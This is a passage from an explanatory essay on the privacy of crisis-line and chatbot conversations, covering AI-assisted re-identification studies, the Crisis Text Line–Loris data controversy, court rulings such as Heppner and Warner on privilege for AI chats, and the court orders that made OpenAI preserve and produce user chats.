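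AI has made it much easier for a stranger to identify the person in an anonymized conversation. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 mock interviews from public information about real people, removed direct identifiers, and told AI agents to work out who each person was. The best agents named the right person in 47 to 48% of cases. Wen and Li then masked all names, including those of places and organizations, in a sample of the interviews that agents had solved. At least one agent still identified the person in 85.3% of that sample.

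A snooper could also use the agents' confidence ratings to discard guesses and keep a fairly reliable list. For six of the systems with web search, high-confidence answers were right 89 to 97% of the time.

These people were easier to find than most texters would be, because Wen and Li chose them from a Reddit forum where people introduce themselves and link to their own websites. In 1,250 real interviews about work, from a dataset that Anthropic published with identifying details removed, the researchers confirmed only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The rate for crisis conversations could be lower, since many texters are young and have little about them online, or higher, since a crisis often involves an event that made the news. Even one match per thousand conversations would expose a thousand people in a million conversations.

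Nobody could have run this attack with so little effort when Loris received its license. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) found in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that an AI agent could do work that would take a human investigator hours. Data that were reasonably anonymous in 2018 may no longer be, and Crisis Text Line keeps its de-identified data indefinitely.

Besides scrubbing conversations, the text line used contracts that banned researchers from re-identifying texters and limited what they could see, and boyd says the Loris agreement had similar terms. The risk to any one texter was therefore probably small. Neither EPIC nor Reierson pointed to anyone Loris had identified. An honest description would have been "we remove your name and restrict who can read this", which promises less than "anonymous".

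### Secrecy, purpose and consent

Much of the argument about Loris treated three separate questions as one: whether outsiders could identify a texter, whether the organization could use her words for a new purpose, and whether she had agreed. An organization can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

EPIC would have objected even if perfect scrubbing had kept everyone at Loris from identifying the music teacher. It argued that no scrubbing technique or wording in the terms could excuse making money from people's most vulnerable moments. Such discomfort is common. Eysenbach (2025), in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, cites research showing that people generally distrust commercial use of health data more than research use. He suggests that Crisis Text Line's main mistake was to rule out commercial sharing and then assume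 that people who accepted research use would accept commercial use too.

EPIC's position is too strong if it means commercial use is always wrong. If the music teacher recovered and then freely agreed to let a company learn from her messages, it is hard to see how the company would wrong her. EPIC's better argument is that a financial tie can make people trust a crisis line less, and someone who doesn't trust it may not write at all. This could harm people who never agreed to the arrangement.

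It is difficult for a crisis line to get valid consent at the start of a conversation. A person thinking about suicide wants an answer but first encounters a link to a legal document, and can't get help from the line without accepting the terms. Reierson adds that the transcripts also contain the volunteers' words, and that minors use the service. Asking a parent for permission could reveal what a teenager was trying to keep private.

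University ethics boards can waive consent for studies of de-identified data after weighing the risks. Pisani and colleagues consider that review an essential safeguard, but Eysenbach points out that many companies have no such board.

It would be better to ask people after the crisis whether their conversations can be reused. Crisis Text Line already sends an optional survey when a conversation ends, and it could add the question there or in a later message to people who have agreed to a follow-up. Fewer people would say yes, and those who did might differ from the rest, so a model trained on their conversations could work less well for the others. That drawback is real but modest compared with using the words of people who never understood the request.

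### What this means for training an assistant

An AI company that wants to train on crisis conversations faces the same issues. To protect confidentiality, it has to consider who reads the text during training and whether the finished model could repeat an unusual story. It should settle these questions before training starts, because deleting the transcripts later would not change the trained model.

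The purpose of the training matters as much. Training a system to notice suicidal messages is close to what boyd defended, since it uses one person's crisis to help the next, but using the same messages to make an assistant better at selling software is close to what Loris did. A general model does both jobs, so a company that trains one on crisis chats cannot easily promise to use them only for safety. It could keep that promise by training a separate model just to detect suicidal messages.

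Contracts can also limit what data may be used for. Shout, a British text line that runs on Crisis Text Line's technology, told the BBC that its agreement lets Crisis Text Line use Shout's data only to provide and improve that technology. Both organizations say that Loris never received Shout's data.

Someone in crisis is unlikely to look for the setting that opts her out of training. Even if she has opted out, Anthropic's exception for flagged chats might cover a message about suicide. A company could instead exclude crisis conversations from training by default and ask for permission later inside the account. It would have to ask discreetly, since a notification about "your conversation on suicide" could appear where someone else could see it.

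### Recent training on crisis transcripts

Researchers have already trained a language model on real suicidal conversations. Aharon, Ben Dayan and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used 150 chats from an Israeli crisis service that volunteers had tagged as containing suicidal thoughts. A psychologist labeled the volunteers' messages by strategy, such as reflecting a feeling or asking about a plan. The team then further trained (fine-tuned) an open-weight Google model on these examples to draft the volunteer's next reply. In a blind comparison of 307 drafts, one expert preferred the full system in 50.2% of cases and a simpler fine-tuned version in 34.5%.

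The project handled the three issues better than the Loris deal did. Because the data were so sensitive, the researchers ran the model on local machines instead of sending the text to an outside AI company. The drafts were meant to help volunteers on crisis lines. According to the paper, both the people seeking help and the volunteers had given informed consent to research with anonymized data. The team tested the system only on old chats, so there is no evidence yet that it helps anyone in a live conversation.

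Other recent projects use far more conversations for narrower tasks. *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies* (2026) used 703,975 conversations from Kids Help Phone, a Canadian service, to label what young people were writing about. *Adapting from Downturns* (2026) studied how volunteers' skills develop across more than 1.5 million Crisis Text Line conversations. The data could not be published because it was considered too private "even in its redacted version". This is a more cautious view of scrubbing than Crisis Text Line took in 2022.

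Invented messages can sometimes replace real ones. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) uses 1,800 messages written by language models, because real ones were unavailable. Half are about crises such as abuse or self-harm. Two clinicians labeled the messages. Invented messages don't expose anyone's actual conversation and may be good enough for testing a filter, but they can miss the ways real people hint at what they mean.

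Crisis Text Line now forbids its volunteers to enter texters' messages into outside AI services for any purpose. Its *Code of Conduct* warns that doing so may breach confidentiality. Under its privacy policy, however, the organization itself can share anonymized conversations with an AI company.

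## Legal privilege for therapists, and the Heppner ruling on AI chats

A crisis line that follows its privacy policy may still have to hand over a conversation if a court orders it to. Legal privilege can prevent this. American courts recognize privileges for only a few relationships, such as those with a lawyer, spouse or therapist, because every privilege keeps relevant evidence from a judge or jury. In 2026, federal judges began to decide whether any existing protection covers chatbot conversations.

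### Why therapists have a privilege

The federal privilege for therapy comes from a case about a police shooting. In June 1991, Mary Lu Redmond, an officer in Hoffman Estates, Illinois, shot and killed Ricky Allen while responding to a call about a fight. The administrator of Allen's estate sued her. Redmond testified that Allen was about to stab someone with a butcher knife, but his relatives testified that he was unarmed. The estate's lawyers learned that Redmond had attended about 50 counseling sessions with Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker, after the shooting. They asked for Beyer's notes to use in cross-examining Redmond.

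The trial judge ordered the two women to produce the notes, and they refused. He told the jury it could presume the notes were unfavorable to Redmond, and the jury awarded the estate $545,000. An appeals court reversed the verdict, and in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) the U.S. Supreme Court agreed, by seven votes to two, that the conversations were privileged.

Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned for the majority that therapy depends on frankness, and that the possibility of disclosure can make a patient hold back. Society also benefits when people get effective treatment. Stevens thought the courts would lose little evidence by recognizing the privilege, because patients who feared disclosure would not make damaging admissions. All 50 states already had some form of the privilege, and a state's promise of confidentiality would mean little to a patient who knew that federal courts would not honor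 it.

The majority included licensed social workers because they provided much of the country's mental health treatment, often to people who couldn't afford a psychiatrist.

The appeals court had recognized a weaker privilege, which a judge could set aside when the need for the evidence outweighed the patient's privacy. Redmond won under that test too, but the Supreme Court rejected the test. Quoting an earlier decision, the Court called an uncertain privilege "little better than no privilege at all", because a patient has to decide what to say before any judge weighs the two interests and cannot know whether her words will stay confidential.

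A known exception is different because the therapist can state it before the patient speaks. The Court expected the privilege to give way if only a therapist's disclosure could avert a serious threat of harm, and it noted that ethical therapists explain the limits of confidentiality at the outset. The promise is therefore conditional, and in 1996 it was also incomplete because the Court left the other limits to later cases.

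Justice Antonin Scalia dissented because he thought the majority had ignored the "occasional injustice" the privilege would cause when someone with a valid claim or defense could not prove it. He argued that people had long taken their troubles to parents, friends and bartenders without any privilege, and that therapy had thrived before it had one. He also objected that the Court had started from an activity, psychotherapy, when the lawyer's privilege belongs to a profession. A privilege for "legal advisors" in general would seem to cover accountants too. The argument for protecting chatbot conversations also starts from the activity rather than the profession.

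Suppose the woman whose husband hits her tells a licensed therapist about it, and his lawyer later asks for the therapist's records. A divorce or custody case would be in state court, where that state's version of the privilege applies. The footnotes in *Jaffee* list Florida, Kentucky, Nevada and Utah among the states with an exception for cases that put the patient's mental condition at issue. If she sued her husband for emotional harm in one of those states, she might have to give his lawyer her therapy records.

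### Advocates and crisis counselors

Federal rules let domestic violence programs disclose a survivor's information when a court orders it. A state privilege gives the program grounds to oppose that order. California, Florida, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania are among the states with a privilege for domestic violence counselors or advocates, and many states have one for sexual assault counselors.

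These counselors don't need a professional license. California requires 40 hours of training and Florida 30, and both require counselors to work or volunteer for an organization that serves victims. The strength of the protection varies. In a criminal case about the abuse, a California judge can order disclosure if the value of the evidence outweighs the harm to the victim and her treatment. The Supreme Court rejected a similar balancing test for therapists.

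A volunteer on a general suicide line may have neither a therapist's license nor a connection to a victims' program, and so may fall outside both kinds of privilege. A texter therefore can't tell from the word "confidential" on the service's website whether a court could obtain the transcript.

### Heppner's documents

In November 2025, FBI agents arrested Bradley Heppner, an executive whom a grand jury had accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. They searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. After learning that he was the target of the investigation, Heppner had used Claude to work out what prosecutors might charge and how he might respond. His lawyers had not told him to use Claude, but they argued that the documents were privileged because he had typed in things they had told him and later shared the results with them.

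In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled on February 10 that attorney-client privilege did not protect Heppner's AI chats, and he explained why a week later. Rakoff believed that no American court had faced the question before. The privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice. Rakoff found that Heppner's chats lacked at least two of these three elements, and perhaps all three.

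Rakoff's simplest ground for rejecting the privilege claim was that Claude is not a lawyer, which he thought was enough on its own. He added that every recognized privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", a phrase from law professor Ira Robbins's *Against an AI Privilege*.

Rakoff next found that the chats were not confidential, relying heavily on Anthropic's privacy policy. In the February 2025 version he cited, Anthropic told users that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training, and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. The policy also allowed disclosure in connection with disputes and litigation, even without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality.

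A clause that a company includes in case it needs it later can therefore weaken a user's position in court even if the company never uses it, which is harsh on users who have never read the policy. But a better policy would not have given Heppner privilege, because Claude would still not have been his lawyer. An AI company cannot create this privilege by contract, so its assistant shouldn't imply that a stricter privacy setting creates it.

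Rakoff found the remaining element, the purpose of the chats, a closer question. Heppner's lawyers argued that he had used Claude in order to talk to them. Rakoff thought the test was whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and when prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give such advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer. Rakoff left open the possibility that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might have counted as something like an expert assisting them. A client's conversations with such an expert can be privileged.

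Heppner did not make the documents privileged by giving them to his lawyers afterwards, because an unprivileged document does not become privileged when a client gives it to a lawyer. Rakoff added in a footnote that if Heppner had typed privileged information into Claude, he had waived the privilege for it. This may be the most practical danger for people outside the criminal courts. For example, a woman who pastes her lawyer's email about custody into a chatbot to get a plainer explanation could, under Rakoff's reasoning, lose the privilege for the email's contents.

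Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation so that each side can plan without the other reading its notes. Rakoff held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner had acted on his own, and his lawyers conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy at the time. A federal criminal rule shields documents that a defendant makes during his own case, but Rakoff read it as limiting only what a defendant must hand over before trial, and agents had taken Heppner's documents under a search warrant.

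### The Michigan ruling of the same day

Also on February 10, in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan protected Sohyon Warner's ChatGPT material. Warner was suing Gilbarco and by then had no lawyer. Gilbarco demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, Warner objected that the company could not "discover what I think; that's my thought process".

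Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti agreed with her. The federal rules for civil cases protect material that a party prepares for litigation, known as work product, and Patti held that a party without a lawyer can claim this protection. Gilbarco argued that she had waived it by using ChatGPT. Patti replied that a party waives it only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one. He wrote that chatbots are "tools, not persons", even if administrators exist in the background.

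The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Patti did not address attorney-client privilege, as the law firm McGuireWoods points out in *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026). Telling almost any outsider can destroy that privilege, whereas work-product protection usually survives unless the opponent is likely to get the material. Warner was also representing herself, so her notes were her side's legal strategy, while Heppner had lawyers and his documents did not reflect their strategy. And Gilbarco sought Warner's preparation materials under civil rules that expressly cover a party's own work.

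Rakoff treated Claude and Anthropic as outsiders who had received Heppner's information, while Patti treated ChatGPT more like a word processor. They would probably still disagree about a civil litigant who has a lawyer but prepares alone with a chatbot.

Patti's approach could help a woman who applies for a protective order without a lawyer and uses a chatbot to draft her statement, if her state's courts follow similar rules. It would not cover what she told the chatbot months earlier about her husband hitting her, when she had no court case in mind. It also would not cover a man's messages to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, because he is not writing them to prepare for litigation.

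In the same order, Patti required Warner to sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor. She said her previous lawyer had obtained such releases, so she may not have objected in principle. Still, Gilbarco got access to her therapists' records but not her ChatGPT conversations. Therapist privilege is generally much stronger, but patients can waive it, and lawsuits often give them reason to.

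### Later rulings, including Kim

In March 2026, a federal court in Colorado sided with Patti in *Morgan v. V2X*. According to the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association, the court reasoned that using AI technically discloses information to a third party, but that an opponent is very unlikely to obtain it unless someone uses legal process to get it. The decision carries less weight because, as Andrea Roth and Rebecca Wexler note in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, V2X had asked only for the name of the AI program, so the court arguably didn't need to rule on the conversations.

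In some other courts, a litigant could lose the work-product argument whether or not she used AI. Law professors Roth and Wexler cite a 1981 decision by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, that material a client prepares is not work product. A federal court in Alabama later applied that rule to notes a defendant had emailed himself about what to discuss with his lawyers.

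*United States v. Kim* raised a different problem because prosecutors went directly to the AI company. They accuse Richard Kim, the former chief executive of Zero Edge, of misleading investors and misusing their money, and they obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to produce his ChatGPT prompts. *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* (Lee, 2026) reports that Kim's lawyers asked the court on June 15, 2026, to block the demand, arguing that it was too broad and would reveal the substance of his privileged conversations with them. Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI to wait while she considered the request.

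A week later she denied the privilege challenge. Roth and Wexler cite the order as an example of a general rule that a claim of privilege does not stop the government from carrying out a valid warrant. The person can usually raise the claim afterwards, and a separate team of government lawyers or an outside expert may first sort the protected material from the rest. The order should not be read as a second *Heppner*, because Kim could still turn out to have a valid privilege for some of the prompts OpenAI had to surrender. By the time that is decided, someone in the government might already have read those prompts while sorting them.

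### Altman's proposal for an AI privilege

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed "something like 'AI privilege'" in a social media post that Roth and Wexler quote, and wrote that "talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". He was protesting against a court order that made OpenAI preserve chats users had marked for deletion, as Whitford (2025) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight to reverse US order preserving user chats*.

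Of the proposals, this one would best protect the man with suicidal thoughts and no therapist. Part of the reasoning in *Jaffee* fits his situation well, since the Supreme Court wanted the privilege to reach people who could not afford a psychiatrist. If his former wife's lawyer demanded the chat in a custody case, a privilege modeled on the therapist's would give him good grounds to refuse.

But Altman's post leaves open who would hold the privilege, what exceptions it would have, and whether it would cover a business plan as well as a confession of despair. A company might like a broad privilege because it would also mean fewer demands for records.

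People who suffer abuse would have particular reason to worry about a broad AI privilege, because it would cover the abuser too. If a husband told a chatbot how he had hit his wife, the chat log could support her application for a protective order, but the privilege might keep it from the judge. Courts make an exception to attorney-client privilege when someone uses a lawyer to further a crime or fraud, and a similar exception would probably cover a request for help with secretly tracking her phone. That exception would not normally cover his account of past violence. Chat logs already serve as evidence in criminal cases where nobody has claimed privilege, including some that concern violence against women.

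### Robbins's objections

Robbins would reject the proposal. He argues that a recognized privilege requires a trusting human relationship, an enforceable duty of confidentiality on the person who hears the secret, communication for the protected purpose, and a public benefit that outweighs the lost evidence. Unlike a lawyer or therapist, a chatbot has no license to lose. It also owes no fiduciary duty (the legal duty to put a client's interests first), and its company can rewrite its terms.

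Robbins compares an AI chat to a private diary, whose intimacy alone does not make it privileged. He fears that if AI chats were privileged, people would route incriminating material through a chatbot to hide it, and courts would struggle to sort billions of mixed conversations by purpose. Companies might also advertise a "confidential therapist" and discourage people from seeking human care.

An AI system's lack of a duty to the user is a stronger objection to privilege than its lack of a professional license. California grants a privilege to domestic violence advocates after 40 hours of training, so states do protect conversations with unlicensed people. But those advocates have accepted a duty to the victim, and an organization is accountable for it. A legislature could impose a comparable duty on an AI company, but would find it harder to supply a human relationship if courts require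 one.

Robbins also doubts that a privilege would make people more candid, because they already tell companies sensitive things without one. Scalia made much the same point about therapy in 1996. This argument is weaker if people speak freely because they wrongly believe the chat is private, since they might stop once they heard about a case like Heppner's. But Robbins is right that nobody has shown how much difference a privilege would make, and the Supreme Court had far more evidence about therapy.

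To protect people in crisis, he proposes confidentiality statutes for settings such as mental health self-help, crisis support and sexual assault resources. These would limit what companies collect, keep and reuse. They would also require audits and plain notices, and allow emergency disclosure under a judge's supervision. Regulators would treat false claims that a chat is "privileged" or "confidential" as deceptive.

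When there is no lawsuit, such a statute would protect the woman and the suicidal man more than a privilege would, because a court is only one possible reader of their chats. It would protect them less once a lawsuit began, because Robbins would let judges decide case by case how much to disclose, using tools such as redaction and private review. The Supreme Court rejected case-by-case weighing for therapists because patients could not predict the result. An assistant could not tell the woman in advance whether her husband's lawyer would get the chat, though she would still be better off than she is now.

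### Protection under existing law

Roth and Wexler argue that both sides overlook protections people may already have. Attorney-client privilege sometimes covers a conversation with someone who is not a lawyer, if the client needs that person's help to get legal advice. The leading case, *United States v. Kovel* (1961), concerned an accountant working for a law firm. Under its test, the helper must have been "necessary, or at least highly useful". The judge saw no significant difference between an interpreter the lawyer supplies and one the client brings along.

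Roth and Wexler would apply the same test to chatbots. They reject the argument that a chatbot is just a tool like Google Docs, because people also consult it for expertise. They also think that training on prompts should not automatically destroy confidentiality. They argue that a client has to take reasonable steps to keep a secret but that the law does not require her to study the technical fine print of an online service, whereas Rakoff held Heppner to the privacy policy.

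A woman with an overworked legal aid lawyer and a 20-minute appointment might ask a chatbot the night before to turn three years of incidents into a timeline, or to translate her account into English. She would have a good argument under this test, especially if her lawyer confirmed that the timeline was necessary. Her argument would be much weaker if she asked the chatbot for a second opinion after the appointment. Some courts apply the test strictly and require more than convenience, so neither outcome is certain.

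The approach would do little for the suicidal man, who has no lawyer or lawsuit. A similar argument might work for a patient whose therapist has asked her to record her moods with a chatbot between sessions, since the chats would then be part of her treatment. Roth and Wexler do not make that argument, and it is more speculative than their argument about lawyers. It also would not cover people who turned to a chatbot because they could not get a therapist.

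The two professors accept that Heppner might have lost even under their test, and that a suspect who asks ChatGPT how to conceal a killing should get no protection. But they think Rakoff was wrong about work product, because the federal rules cover material made by the parties themselves. This is their strongest criticism, since it rests on the wording of the rules and requires no new theory about AI.

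### Laws and a possible narrower privilege

When Robbins wrote in November 2025, no statute defined an AI privilege. Roth and Wexler, writing after the June 2026 order in *Kim*, still treat it as something courts or legislatures could create. Some legislation follows the route Robbins prefers. A 2025 Utah law bars companies that offer mental health chatbots from selling or sharing users' identifiable health information and messages, with exceptions. The law does not give users a privilege in court. It is also aimed at chatbots that people would reasonably take to offer therapy, so it may not cover a general assistant.

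A legislature could also extend the advocate's privilege to dedicated chatbots such as Ruth when a covered victims' program offers them. Existing laws generally require a trained human counselor, so a conversation with software alone probably does not qualify. This would avoid two problems with Altman's proposal. The privilege would belong to the victim, so it would not protect an abuser who confided in a general assistant, and a judge could identify the protected conversations by the service that hosted them. A similar privilege could cover suicide prevention services. Someone who typed the same words into a general assistant would remain unprotected, a serious drawback because many people will start there.

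### What a full privilege would leave open

Even if legislators gave every chat the same privilege as a therapy session, the AI company could still read it, keep it and train on it, because privilege does not regulate what a company does with its own records. In August 2026, OpenAI argued that a user could not sue over the disclosure of her information because she had accepted terms saying that her prompts might go to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). The next month, two users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors review millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Privilege would not settle either dispute. For talking to an AI to be like talking to a doctor, the company would also need something like the duties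 a doctor has outside the courtroom.

Leaks would do harm even if the chats were privileged. If a woman's husband opened her account, or a hacker published her chats, a judge might refuse to admit them as evidence, but her husband would already know what she had written.

Even with a privilege, the police could come to her house. A privilege alone would not stop a company from reporting her message on its own initiative, because the company would not be responding to a court's demand. Officers could act on the report that evening, and the privilege might not matter until months later, if a prosecutor wanted to use the chat at a trial.

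A chatbot privilege would also have exceptions. Like the therapist's privilege, it probably wouldn't apply to some serious threats, reports of suspected child abuse, or lawsuits that put the user's own mental health at issue.

Even if the chat were fully privileged, an assistant could truthfully tell the woman only that a court usually could not force anyone to reveal it. Today it cannot tell her even that. If she asks whether the chat is privileged, the assistant should say it probably isn't, advise her not to paste in anything her lawyer has told her, and suggest she ask a lawyer or a local advocate which conversations her state protects.

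## Deleted ChatGPT conversations and court orders

A woman who learns that her chat probably isn't privileged may decide to delete it. OpenAI normally erases deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days. But for more than four months in 2025, a federal court order in an unrelated copyright lawsuit required the company to keep them.

How much such an order could harm her depends on whether the record is only preserved, or also produced or published. A preserved record stays with the company, and nobody outside has to see it. A produced record goes to the other side in a lawsuit, whose lawyers and experts can then read it, usually under an order to keep it confidential. Anyone, including her husband, can read a published record, such as one in a public court filing.

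### The order to preserve deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using millions of its articles without permission. Other news publishers brought similar cases, and the federal court in Manhattan handles them together. One issue is how often ChatGPT repeats the publishers' articles, and the most direct evidence is users' conversations with it.

In January 2025, the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to order OpenAI to preserve all its conversation logs. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't told her whether it would. In her *Order* of May 13, 2025, Wang directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

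Wang gave her reasons three days later. She imagined a user who had found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, heard about the lawsuit, and asked OpenAI to delete everything. If such people delete more chats than others, the remaining chats will understate the copying. OpenAI answered that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, which the publishers had not begun to analyze. In a May 14 letter, OpenAI also objected that the order made it disregard "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments" to its users.

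OpenAI appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who sided with Wang in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright. That is plausible, but it is a weak reason to keep everyone's deleted chats. People delete chats for many reasons, and a woman hiding from her husband has an especially strong one. It is also unclear whether the deleted chats contained more copied news than the others. OpenAI sampled the deletions under a court order, but the results are blacked out in the publishers' public filing.

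The order covered free and paid personal accounts, small-business Team accounts, and temporary chats. It also covered most developers who build products on OpenAI's models. Aimee, the chatbot for abuse survivors, runs on those models, so OpenAI may have had to keep what survivors typed to Aimee.

Wang excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, from the order, and OpenAI told universities that their accounts were unaffected too. The order also did not affect developers with a zero data retention agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their chats. The Washington Post notes that people with personal accounts cannot get such an agreement.

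Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that companies that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data. That is a little unfair, because many users want to be able to return to their old chats. But the exemption for zero-retention customers supports his argument, since OpenAI had no copies of their chats for a court to preserve.

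OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025. It continued to hold some data dating from April to September of that year because the publishers still wanted it, but this data did not include conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

### What OpenAI told users about deletion

Twenty-three days after Wang issued the order, OpenAI explained it in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (June 5, 2025). The page listed which accounts the order affected and said that only a small legal and security team could open the preserved chats. But it began with a letter from Brad Lightcap, then the chief operating officer, that still listed "permanent removal" of deleted chats within 30 days among the tools OpenAI gave its users, even though the page later explained that the company had to keep those chats.

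The full retention policy on the page remained accurate under the order because it had an exception for legal and security reasons. Lightcap's shorter version left out that exception, so it became inaccurate. OpenAI announced the end of the order on October 22, almost four weeks after it happened.

Even OpenAI's statement that it was keeping deleted chats may have been partly wrong. In July 2026 the publishers, filing as the News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding and destroying evidence. They allege that it kept deleting chats after the May order, including more than a million that the publishers had chosen for a sample. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). If the publishers are right, some users had more privacy in the summer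 after the order than OpenAI had told them, but had no way to find out.

### The order to produce 20 million chats

Preserving the conversations did not by itself give the publishers access to them. The publishers first asked for 1.4 billion conversations and later for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample and offered to search it for text from the publishers' articles instead. In November 2025, Wang ordered the company to remove identifying details and produce all 20 million. Stein affirmed her decision on January 5, 2026, and rejected the argument that it invaded users' privacy, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported.

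The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample left out deleted chats, temporary chats and Enterprise chats. Deleting an old chat early enough therefore protected it from the publishers' lawyers.

OpenAI told users about the demand in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). It gave the dates of the sample, explained that the chats were selected at random, and said that the Times's outside lawyers and their technical consultants would probably read them. This was a fuller account than most companies would give, but an individual user could not learn from it whether her chats were in the sample.

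Removing identifying details from the logs caused another dispute. OpenAI's first version, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, or over a thousand per log by Wang's estimate. She called the logs "unusable" at a hearing, and a week later OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions. Crisis Text Line faced the same trade-off between anonymity and usefulness.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The experts in the case have since drawn on 108 million conversations, more than five times the number OpenAI told its users about in November. Other AI companies face similar demands. Anthropic agreed to produce five million conversations in a separate lawsuit, according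 to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*.

### Whether the publishers needed the chats

Without the logs, the publishers would have had to accept OpenAI's assurance that ChatGPT's copying of articles was "a rare bug". They also blame OpenAI for the long dispute over a sample. They allege that it told the court it couldn't search its logs when it already had the tools to do so and 78 million conversations from which it had removed identifying details. They say these false claims wasted more than eight months of work on a sample and left them with a smaller one than they had asked for.

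OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that the company's expert searched the 20 million conversations and found 24 word-for-word copies, or about one per 830,000 conversations. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts found lower rates.

OpenAI now relies on the low rate in its own defense, which supports the judges' view that conversations without copied text were relevant too, so the intrusion may not have been pointless. The count leaves out close paraphrases, and the publishers argue that the sample has too few chats in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web. A neutral expert searching on OpenAI's own machines might have answered much of the question with less exposure of users' conversations. As of early November 2026, the court had not ruled on the main copyright issues (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against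 New York Times*).

Few of the chats seem to have become public. PPC Land describes one that OpenAI quoted in its own brief, a real user's 2024 exchange with ChatGPT about when Hurricane Helene would make landfall. The exchange is harmless, but it shows that a user's words can end up in a public filing even when the company has fought to keep chats private.

### NNEDV's warning for survivors

In June 2025, NNEDV warned that survivors might believe deleted and temporary chats were private. In NNEDV's *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* (2025), its president, Stephanie Love-Patterson, described "real risks for exposure, misuse, or weaponization in court." NNEDV attorney Torek explained these risks more fully in *For Survivors Using Chatbots, ‘Delete’ Doesn’t Always Mean Deleted* (2025). Survivors ask chatbots about restraining orders, shelters and custody,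 often after being told to leave no digital trace. An opponent in court could use a preserved chat to attack a survivor's credibility or fitness as a parent.

The copyright case itself probably put few survivors in danger, because the publishers' experts were looking for news articles and the 20 million conversations did not include deleted ones. Torek suggests that chats stored separately may be less protected from breaches, but this is speculative because OpenAI restricted access to them.

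Torek's argument is much stronger for other lawsuits. If a husband's lawyer asks OpenAI for a chat that the wife deleted a month or so earlier, the company can normally answer that it no longer has the chat. While the preservation order was in force, it might not have been able to say that. Torek asks companies to disclose clearly when legal duties may override deletion, and to notify users when such a duty is likely to arise. OpenAI could have met this modest request with a notice beside the delete button.

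### How chats usually reach court

Most chats that reach court do so without a dispute over deletion. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a Washington Post review of 12 cases, which shows several ordinary ways that chats get there. In a few of the known criminal cases, the AI company itself had contacted the authorities.

The simplest way for police to get someone's ChatGPT conversations is with that person's consent. Police in Missouri suspected a student of damaging 17 cars in a campus parking lot, and he agreed to let them search his phone. They found that on the night of the damage he had asked ChatGPT, "Is there any way they could know it was me". He later pleaded guilty. People can generally refuse such a search unless the police have a warrant, but Michael Price, a lawyer at the National Association of Criminal Defense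 Lawyers, told the Post that most people consent.

If someone refuses, the police can ask a judge for a warrant to search the person's devices, as they did with Heppner, or to make the AI company hand over the chats. Under its December 2025 policy, OpenAI gives American police the content of chats only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, except in emergencies. A subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval, is enough for account information.

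People in private lawsuits can also send OpenAI a subpoena. In guidance from April 2026, OpenAI promises to notify users before disclosing their data in these cases "where legally possible and appropriate". The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, generally stops email and messaging services from giving the contents of messages to someone who has only a civil subpoena. Whether that law protects chatbot conversations is unsettled.

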